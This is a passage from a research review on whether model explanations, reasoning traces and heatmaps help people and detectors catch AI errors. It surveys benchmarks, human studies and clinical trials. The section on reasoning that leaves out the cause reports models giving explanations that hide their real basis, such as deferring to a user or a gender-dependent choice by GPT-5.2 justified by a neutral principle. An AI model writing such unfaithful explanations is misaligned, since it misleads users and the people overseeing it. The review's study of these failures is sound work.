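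Answer agreement works well for current reasoning models, although reasoning makes their errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Each version answered every question eight times. If $n$ of the answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same is

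$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If a model wrongly answers 12 four times and 15 once, $C = 0.6$. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the smaller model's average $C$ rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. Average $C$ rose for both model sizes on all five benchmarks, and the pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that both versions got wrong at least twice.

Agreement still had an error AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 with reasoning, compared with 0.95 without it. On the other four benchmarks, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. Asking the model again is useful, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi compared answers rather than explanations, so we don't know whether the reasoning behind repeated mistakes is equally repetitive.

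### Long reasoning as a warning sign

Wrong reasoning traces tend to be longer than correct ones. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. However, the lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially. Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference, since hard problems take longer and lead to more mistakes.

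Length also matters among attempts at the same question, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest attempt instead of a random one raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by between 2.2 and 15.7 percentage points, and choosing the longest lowered it by between 5.4 and 18.8 points. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls.

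The relation between length and accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's MATH-500 solutions into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. QwQ's accuracy declined less, and its longest solutions were not its least accurate. Qwen3's accuracy varied little with length. The Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with Althoubi's finding that length predicted errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of at least 0.84 for all eight models tested, including four versions of Qwen3. Differences in model size or maximum permitted length might explain the discrepancy.

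On some tasks, answers with longer reasoning are slightly better. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) measured how accurately models extracted causes and effects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest reasoning traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest.

Length was a much better signal in Althoubi's study when the model had to produce an answer than when it chose from a list. The error AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses limit every signal on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions, guesses at random on the rest, and is right on a share $a$ overall. Then $K/a$ of its correct answers come from knowledge,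 and the best possible error AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{K}{a}\right)$$

The small model Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of hard four-option science questions correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model knew about 18% of the answers, and roughly half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Even a perfect reading of its reasoning could therefore reach an error AUROC of at most 0.735.

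Althoubi also combined the length of the reasoning with answer agreement, counts of hedging words and three other signals. The combination improved on agreement alone by about 0.012 on average when the test included MATH-500, the benchmark used for fitting. On the four other benchmarks, the average gain was zero. A user who can ask the same question several times and compare the answers may therefore learn nothing more from the length of the reasoning.

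### Hedging and second thoughts

Expressions of doubt may signal an error. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedges and words such as "alternatively" and "however" were more common in wrong responses. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found more phrases like "I think" and "might" in the incorrect explanations that models wrote while categorising classroom talk.

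Much of this signal may come from length, since longer texts contain more hedges. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.61. The classroom study also measured hedges per 100 words, so length alone is unlikely to explain its result. Still, hedging seems to be a weak signal once length is accounted for.

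Hedges are even rarer in the final answer, which is often all that users see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They asked each question once in full and once with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer, and they guessed at the rest.

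Across both versions, the models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones, even though the models had to guess what the incomplete questions were about.

Backtracking, where a model abandons or revises an earlier step, can be a sign of trouble or of careful work. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined reasoning traces on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. By one of its criteria, between 93% and 96% of correct traces on the 2024 problems contained backtracking, so backtracking alone is weak evidence of a wrong answer. Correct traces typically began backtracking after about 2,000 words and wrong ones after about 3,000. In the last part of the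 trace, wrong traces were in a phase of heavy revision nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 2% for correct ones. This comparison used relative position in the trace, so the difference isn't just a result of wrong traces being longer.

A reader can't tell from the word "wait" alone whether a model might still change its answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that before the probability of the answer jumps, "wait" often introduces a new idea, while after the jump it usually introduces a check of a solution the model has already reached. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found "wait" and "but" among the most frequent markers both before and after the model had settled on its answer.

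### The structure of a reasoning trace

Structure is a better guide than length to whether a model's reasoning ends in a correct answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) mapped the reasoning of ten models and measured the share of steps that belonged to failed branches. In all ten, this share predicted correctness better than length or the amount of reviewing did.

In November 2026, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned each trace into a graph of how its written steps depend on one another. These graphs describe the text, unlike attribution graphs, which trace the model's internal computation. The method works as follows:

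1. Split the trace into steps at words such as "therefore" and "however".
2. Ask a language model whether each later step depends on each earlier one, and how. It might infer a result, for example, or repeat one.
3. Merge steps that repeat the same content.
4. Train a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections between steps, to predict whether the final answer is right.

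The network takes as input each step's position and connections, but not its words. The table shows how often it correctly predicted whether an answer was right on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reasoning model | Length alone | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 64.8% |

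Predictions from the graph were more accurate than predictions from length for every model, but even the best were wrong about three times in ten. These figures are accuracies rather than AUROCs, so if right and wrong answers were not equally common, always predicting the more common outcome would score above 50%.

Banfi and colleagues then used an attribution method to see which steps influenced the graph network's predictions. In traces that the network correctly identified as successful, the most influential steps were in the first 20–25%, where the model typically planned its approach and divided up the problem. In failed traces, the most influential steps were in the middle and often combined many earlier lines of reasoning. These attributions explain the graph network's predictions, not the behavior of the language model that wrote the trace. A step that combines many lines of reasoning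 might cause a mistake, or it might be the model's attempt to recover from one.

The graph's structure was almost useless for finding the faulty step. A second network, trained to label steps, recognised 66.5% of redundant ones but only 7.9% of those containing an error, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and uses the result correctly, the graph looks the same as if it had written 56. Finding that mistake requires checking the step's content, as does judging whether InstructGPT's explanations are factual.

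The graph did improve on a measure of confidence when choosing among several attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made five attempts at each of 600 questions, with an average accuracy of 43.2%. Choosing by the graph raised accuracy to 54.5%, and combining the graph with the model's uncertainty about each word raised it to 56.1%, at least 4.5 points higher than using uncertainty alone. This is good evidence that structure contains information the confidence measure doesn't capture, although choosing the best of five attempts is easier than deciding whether to trust a single answer.

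### Explanations that help predict the model

Even if an explanation doesn't reveal whether an answer is right, it might show how the model makes its decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictions are right with probability $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the normalised gain is

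$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about 35% of the mistakes. Across all 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes. Much of this improvement doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the average share of mistakes removed for the leading GPT-5 models only fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For Qwen3, the short explanations written for users helped more than the full reasoning traces, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long.

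Chen and colleagues proved that knowing when a model is wrong takes some knowledge of the task as well as the ability to predict what the model will do.

The models also rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. The table compares these ratings with how much the explanations helped and how often the answers were right.

| Stated confidence | Improvement in predicting the model | Model's answers that were right |
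|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Stated confidence tracked how informative the explanation was, but not whether the answer was right. Low-confidence answers had the highest accuracy, though they made up only about 2% of the total. The table also pools all the models and datasets, which could distort the comparison if a few models or easy tasks supplied most of the low-confidence answers. The link between confidence and informative explanations held for the proprietary models but was inconsistent for the smaller open ones.

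Stated confidence can predict errors better on other tasks. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models rated their confidence from 1 to 100 on science and health questions, and the best way of asking for these ratings gave an error AUROC of 0.772. Many of the questions in Mayne and colleagues' study require predictions about people from a few facts, such as whether an employee will soon leave a company, and the right answer may depend on things the model cannot know.

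### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A wrong answer can come with a good explanation in two different ways. In the first, the model reasons correctly from a false premise. Suppose a medicine has a daily limit of 4 grams, but a model has learned that the limit is 6. Asked about a patient who has already taken 4 grams, it might write that the limit is 6 grams, so another gram is safe. This explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer, and each step follows from the one before. A reader who knows or looks up the limit will catch the error, but one who checks only the logic will not.

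Now suppose the user suggests that another gram is safe, and the model agrees for that reason but writes the same explanation. The model's fault is deferring to the user, which the explanation leaves out. A reader who checked the limit would still find that the answer is wrong, but wouldn't learn that the model might defer to other users on other questions.

Researchers have often tested for such omissions by planting a cue that pushes a model towards one answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. Mayne and colleagues argue that this test is becoming less useful because the newest models increasingly resist the cues. They instead measured how often an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. This happened with between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model.

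Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do if continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable and contains no false statement about the case, but it can't account for both decisions. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

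In the puzzles given to InstructGPT, even an explanation made up after the fact had to contradict the text to support a wrong answer. Questions that call for judgement leave more room for accurate explanations of wrong answers. A model that wrongly predicts heart disease can accurately list a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol but give them too much weight. In Ye and Durrett's task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations often relied on common sense that couldn't be checked against the text. On this task, 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers, but only 62% of the answers were right.

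## Do people catch more errors when they see explanations?

Scoring a heatmap with a program doesn't show how a person would interpret it. A radiologist knows what a collapsed lung looks like and might notice something that no simple score measures, but might also be wrongly reassured by the heatmap.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps for image classifiers and similar systems. Of the 47 that compared showing heatmaps with showing no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects.

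Much of the variation in results depends on the task. In some studies, people predicted the model's output or looked for its flaws. In others, they classified the picture themselves with the model's help. Müller found that heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the model, usually when the model was wrong. They rarely helped people classify pictures, and only when the model was right.

### Predicting the model's answers and failures

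Someone who understands a model should be able to tell when it will fail. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or what it would answer. In some conditions, workers learned what the model had done after each of their first 50 guesses. In some conditions, they saw an explanation, which was a Grad-CAM map, a map of the model's attention, or a chart of its confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves).

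Always predicting success would have been right 58% of the time. Workers without feedback scored 63%, and feedback raised this to about 76%. None of the explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback.

Feedback worked because the model's answers followed patterns that people could learn. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the same task, reports that a researcher who worked on such models scored 80% without feedback, while a researcher from another area of computer vision scored 60%. The comparison includes only two people, but it also suggests that experience with the model matters.

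The Grad-CAM maps did contain some information about failures. A neural network that predicted failures from the question and the map was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and general features of the image. But these networks learned from tens of thousands of examples, while the workers had 50. Another network, which used only the model's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers, reached 81%.

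*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a benefit from showing people heatmaps. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, but not for the photograph itself. Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

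The network was wrong on 8 of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right about two thirds of the time. Across all conditions, they predicted 79% of its correct detections, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Participants who saw heatmaps apparently predicted 49% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. If the groups with and without heatmaps were the same size, this implies that heatmaps raised accuracy from about 30% to 44% on misses and from about 45% to 49% on false alarms, while barely changing it on correct detections. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the network's errors, although participants still predicted these no better than chance. This is weak evidence because there were only four misses and four false alarms, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about individual types of outcome.

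Heatmaps also changed what people focused on. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants who saw heatmaps mostly named parts of the animal, such as ears and legs, while those who didn't more often mentioned the background or the colours. A heatmap can't easily show that a photograph is too dark or blurred, so it might distract people from such causes of failure.

### Guessing the wrong label

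In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told workers that a model had mislabeled a photograph, showed them the photograph with its correct label, and asked them to pick the model's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made with three methods. The two experiments involved 150 workers in total.

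In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 63% with heatmaps and 73% without. The table shows the second experiment's results by the apparent cause of the error.

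| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Model named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Model relied on the background or context | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Heatmaps did significant harm only in the third and fourth rows. The study's design may explain much of the harm for classes that look alike. The other four options were random labels from a list of 1,000, so if the photograph showed one species of fox, another fox might be the only sensible choice. Workers could see this without a heatmap, and five maps of the same animal might have distracted them.

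The result for backgrounds is more surprising, because a heatmap should show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. In one example, the model predicted a shower curtain in a bathroom that may not have had one. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 18 such photographs. Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmap methods may also work poorly on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

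### Judging a prediction from its explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They didn't see the name of the predicted class, so they had to rely on the explanation.

The studies covered Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, and shows that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with typical parts of training images, such as the wing of a particular bird. The last column of the table gives the error AUROC that the percentages imply if people's judgements are used as a yes-or-no failure detector.

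| Pictures and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.60 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already expect. But they had no group without explanations, and such a group would have had nothing to judge because the class names were hidden. The studies therefore can't show how much of this belief the explanations caused.

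Kim and colleagues also tried a task that made it harder for participants to simply agree with the model. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the correct class. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as random guessing. When asked which class the model had predicted, they still identified it for 53.6% of its errors. The heatmap for the predicted class apparently looked distinctive whether or not the prediction was correct.

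In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) also asked people to pick the correct class's heatmap out of four, in a smaller set of surveys with 20 to 25 responses each. People picked correctly most often with Grad-CAM, 43.9% of the time. With integrated gradients, they picked correctly 22.2% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

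Hiding the class names makes these tasks harder than real ones, because people can't use what they know about the classes. If the prediction is shown as "class 2" instead of "train", for example, they don't know to check whether the heatmap highlights rails. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the HIVE results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on other grounds, arguing that the studies asked for overly fine ratings of vague qualities and hid the similarity scores that such models use to make predictions.

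### An explanation that gives the answer away

Perhaps heatmaps fail because current methods for making them are poor. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, using an artificial "oracle" heatmap designed to point to the right answer. The 43 participants, who had some experience of machine learning, compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One model had learned from bad labels and mostly detected cars. For each new picture, participants judged which model was more likely to be right.

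The oracle followed simple rules. If a model detected a bus or train, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle if there was one. If the model detected neither, its heatmap highlighted some other object. When both models gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter heatmap. The difference between the two heatmaps always indicated the correct choice, but nobody told the participants the rules.

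Participants with the oracle were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% without an explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, accuracy fell to 48.9%, a drop just short of significance after correction for the number of comparisons. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the model's answer. The oracle group scored 68.1% and the group without explanations 56.9%, and this difference wasn't significant either.

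The study had only about six people in each of its seven groups, too few to confirm or exclude an improvement of eight points, which would matter in practice. The results therefore don't show that a perfect heatmap is useless. But participants clearly found the maps hard to read. One who saw the oracle during training concluded that a model was looking for "long horizontal smears".

The oracle seemed to help people notice the defect. About 42% of those who saw it mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without explanations. As with the snow behind the wolves, knowing about a flaw didn't necessarily help people decide which individual predictions to trust.

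### Deciding with the model's help

In most real uses, a person makes the decision and can accept or ignore the model's advice. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed alone, some also saw a model's guess, and some saw the guess with a heatmap. To test whether a bad heatmap would act as a warning, Chu and colleagues kept the model's guesses the same and changed only the heatmaps. They used real integrated-gradients maps, maps from another model that had learned to rely on the background, and random blobs around the edge of the picture.

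| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the model that used the background | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model's guess helped, but the differences between the last four rows were not significant. Participants' guesses stayed about as close to the model's when the heatmap was obviously faulty as when it wasn't, even when the model was far off. They rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, and the real ones 5.4. Some participants noticed the problem. One complained that the model seemed to be looking in the wrong places. Another saw that it had missed the face but went along with its guesses because they sounded about right.

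That second participant reasoned sensibly, since the random maps had nothing to do with the quality of the guesses and ignoring them was the best strategy. The experiment shows that people don't automatically distrust a prediction with an odd heatmap, although the case for heatmaps as a safeguard assumes they do.

Heatmaps barely changed how well three radiologists detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023). The radiologists read 160 X-rays with the model's prediction, then looked at each one again with a heatmap. They found 64% of the collapsed lungs before seeing the heatmap and 65% after, and correctly cleared 84% of the other X-rays both times.

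Wollek and colleagues also report results that exclude the cases the model got wrong, so we can subtract these from the full results to get the results for the model's errors. The counts below add up the readings of all three radiologists.

| Correct readings | Before heatmap | After heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, model right | 162 of 210 | 165 of 210 |
| Collapsed lung, model wrong | 49 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
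| No collapsed lung, model right | 56 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No collapsed lung, model wrong | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |

When the model missed a collapsed lung, the radiologists usually missed it too, and the heatmaps led to a net gain of only two correct readings. The wrong prediction may have misled them, or these may have been the hardest cases. The radiologists had also already given an answer and may have been reluctant to change it. Of the 160 heatmaps, 20 were artificial or random. Three readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

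### A deliberately biased model

The closest test of explanations as a safeguard is a 2023 randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed them from their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Three of the cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Without the model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

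In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a model's biased predictions made clinicians much less accurate. Heatmaps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they didn't help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

This trial is harder to dismiss than the studies with online workers, because the participants were trained clinicians and the maps highlighted the wrong features. Most participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' snow study did notice the flaw, but they were judging a model as a whole. The clinicians diagnosed one patient at a time and saw only a few biased predictions, so they had less chance to spot a pattern. It is also easier to recognise snow behind a wolf than to interpret a heatmap over bone.

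Two studies from 2026 examine how doctors use AI advice, but neither isolates the effect of an explanation. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays and said whether they would order a CT scan, first without the AI's markings and then with them. The markings changed which patients would get a scan but did not reduce the number of scans. They showed the AI's finding and its location together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares doctors with and without an AI assistant and counts how often they submit a wrong diagnosis that the assistant has suggested. Using the same count to compare doctors who see explanations with doctors who see only the advice would directly measure whether explanations help them resist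 bad advice.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Written explanations can make people more likely to accept a model's mistake. In Kayser, Menzat and colleagues' *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

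Overall, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants also liked the written explanations best and thought the model that wrote them was more accurate than the one with heatmaps, although both gave equally accurate advice.

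Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation of wrong advice could still get a high rating if, for example, it accurately described a shadow in the lung but attributed it to the wrong disease. When wrong advice came with a written explanation rated in the more accurate half, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than when it came with no explanation.

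Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice, that is, when a right answer had a good explanation or a wrong answer had a poor one. In those cases, combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A doctor can't tell in advance which kind of case they have. Explanations of wrong advice tended to contain less correct information, but Kayser and colleagues selected the cases to cover the whole range of quality, so the balance of benefit and harm could differ in a hospital.

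A similar pattern appears with language models. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Half the answers were wrong. The explanations included words highlighted by two attribution methods or by other people, and text written by ChatGPT.

Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations did worse. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality and trust, yet the people who saw them had the best average score. People who saw no explanation also did better on average than those who saw ChatGPT's explanations or human highlighting, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants who distrusted the AI had an advantage. If 95% of the answers had been right, the most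 distrustful participants might have done worst.

The two experiments suggest that asking users whether an explanation is helpful is a poor way to find out whether it helps them catch errors. An explanation that makes a right answer more convincing will often make a wrong one more convincing too.

### Predictions the model is unsure of

Many systems send their least confident predictions to a person, who might find an explanation useful. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed a test for this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019). They gave people a text that a classifier had labelled with low confidence and an explanation, and asked them to choose the most likely class and say whether they were confident.

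In the test for high-confidence predictions, people saw only the text fragments that an explanation method had picked out as evidence, and guessed the class of the whole document. The method scored well if they guessed the class that the model had predicted, so when the model was wrong, the method got credit for leading people to the same wrong class. This is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation reflects the model, but someone reviewing an uncertain prediction wants to know the right class, so a method could do well on one test and badly on the other.

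Heatmaps can also make people less wary of low-confidence predictions. Müller describes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which heatmaps made people agree more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones, compared with no explanation.

A simple calculation shows why this lowers accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and its confident predictions are right 95% of the time and its unconfident ones 55% of the time. If a person rejects ten more confident predictions at random, they lose, on average, about nine correct decisions. Accepting ten more unconfident predictions at random gains only about one. People don't choose at random, but they would have to be very good at spotting errors to make up the difference.

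In the same study, when the model was wrong with high confidence, people did better with heatmaps than with explanations that showed similar examples. This result is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that heatmaps were better than no explanation.

Müller also looked at studies that compared heatmaps with the model's confidence score, which tests whether heatmaps help people beyond what confidence provides. Adding heatmaps improved people's performance in some of these studies, made no difference in others, and sometimes made it worse. In Cau and colleagues' study, confidence scores helped people adjust how often they agreed with the model, but heatmaps did not.

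### When heatmaps help with wrong predictions

According to Müller, a heatmap helps when the task depends on knowing which part of the image the model uses, as it did with the classifier that relied on snow. People also tend to assume that an image they find easy is easy for the model too. A heatmap can correct this assumption, which may be why some studies found heatmaps most useful when the model misclassified a familiar object.

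Heatmaps don't help people catch errors when the model uses the right part of the image but still misclassifies it. Müller gives the example of a model that often confused two similar species of fox. Heatmaps didn't help people learn which species it would choose, presumably because the maps highlighted the fox either way and looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. Automated detectors have the same difficulty, and the confident false positives in the chest X-ray study seem to be errors of this kind.

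The fox experiment was one of three in which Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers. In the other two, heatmaps helped people detect a bias and learn how a model told two similar kinds of leaf apart. The instructions were the same in all three, so the difference in results probably came from what the maps showed.

Whether explanations help people also depends on the type of defect. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues that Müller reviewed, heatmaps helped people judge a model more realistically if it relied on a misleading background. They didn't help if the model had learned from wrong labels or if the pictures were unlike its training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and look only at the predicted labels.

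Shen and Huang's results don't fit this account neatly, because heatmaps lowered accuracy on errors that seemed to come from the background. This is possibly because their participants saw unrelated errors by a generally good classifier, while participants in studies of biased models often see the same mistake several times and can learn to recognise it. Jabbour and colleagues' trial doesn't fit well either, because clinicians still followed the model's advice when the maps highlighted irrelevant features. However, they were diagnosing patients rather than looking for flaws in the model, and Müller found that heatmaps helped in tasks of that kind only when the model was right. In one medical study, heatmaps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present but led them to diagnose healthy patients as ill.

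More accurate heatmaps may not solve the problem. Several studies in the review deliberately made the maps worse, and this had surprisingly little effect on performance. In one, well-placed maps made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Some studies added information about what the model had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar pictures from the training data or how strongly the model had responded to particular concepts. In all six studies that tested this, people did better than with ordinary heatmaps. For the foxes, such an explanation might at least show which species' features the model had responded to.

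## Can explaining a known error show why the model made it?

A developer who already knows the right answer can use an explanation to try to find out why the model preferred the wrong one, rather than to detect the error. The reason might show how to fix the model or which of its other predictions to distrust.

### Why this class and not the other?

An ordinary attribution explains the score of one class. A contrastive attribution explains the difference between the scores of two classes, which for a known error are the predicted class and the true one. If $\phi_i(c)$ is how much part $i$ of the input contributes to the logit of class $c$, the contrastive attribution is

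$$D_i = \phi_i(\text{predicted}) - \phi_i(\text{true})$$

Suppose a classifier labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its logits are 5 for "wolf" and 4 for "husky", and both would be 0 for a blank image.

| Part of the image | Contribution to "wolf" | Contribution to "husky" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

A heatmap for "wolf" would mostly highlight the animal, which would make the mistake look reasonable. The last column shows that the animal is slightly stronger evidence for "husky" than for "wolf", and that the snow puts "wolf" ahead.

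With gradients or integrated gradients, subtracting one logit's attribution from the other's gives the same result as explaining the difference between the two logits. The subtraction also removes anything the network adds equally to every logit. Such a shared term can change the attribution map for a single logit without affecting the predictions.

If the contributions simply added up, removing the snow would leave "husky" ahead by 0.3. But a neural network may respond differently to the same animal on a different background, so the attribution suggests a cause that still needs to be tested.

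### Testing a suspected cause

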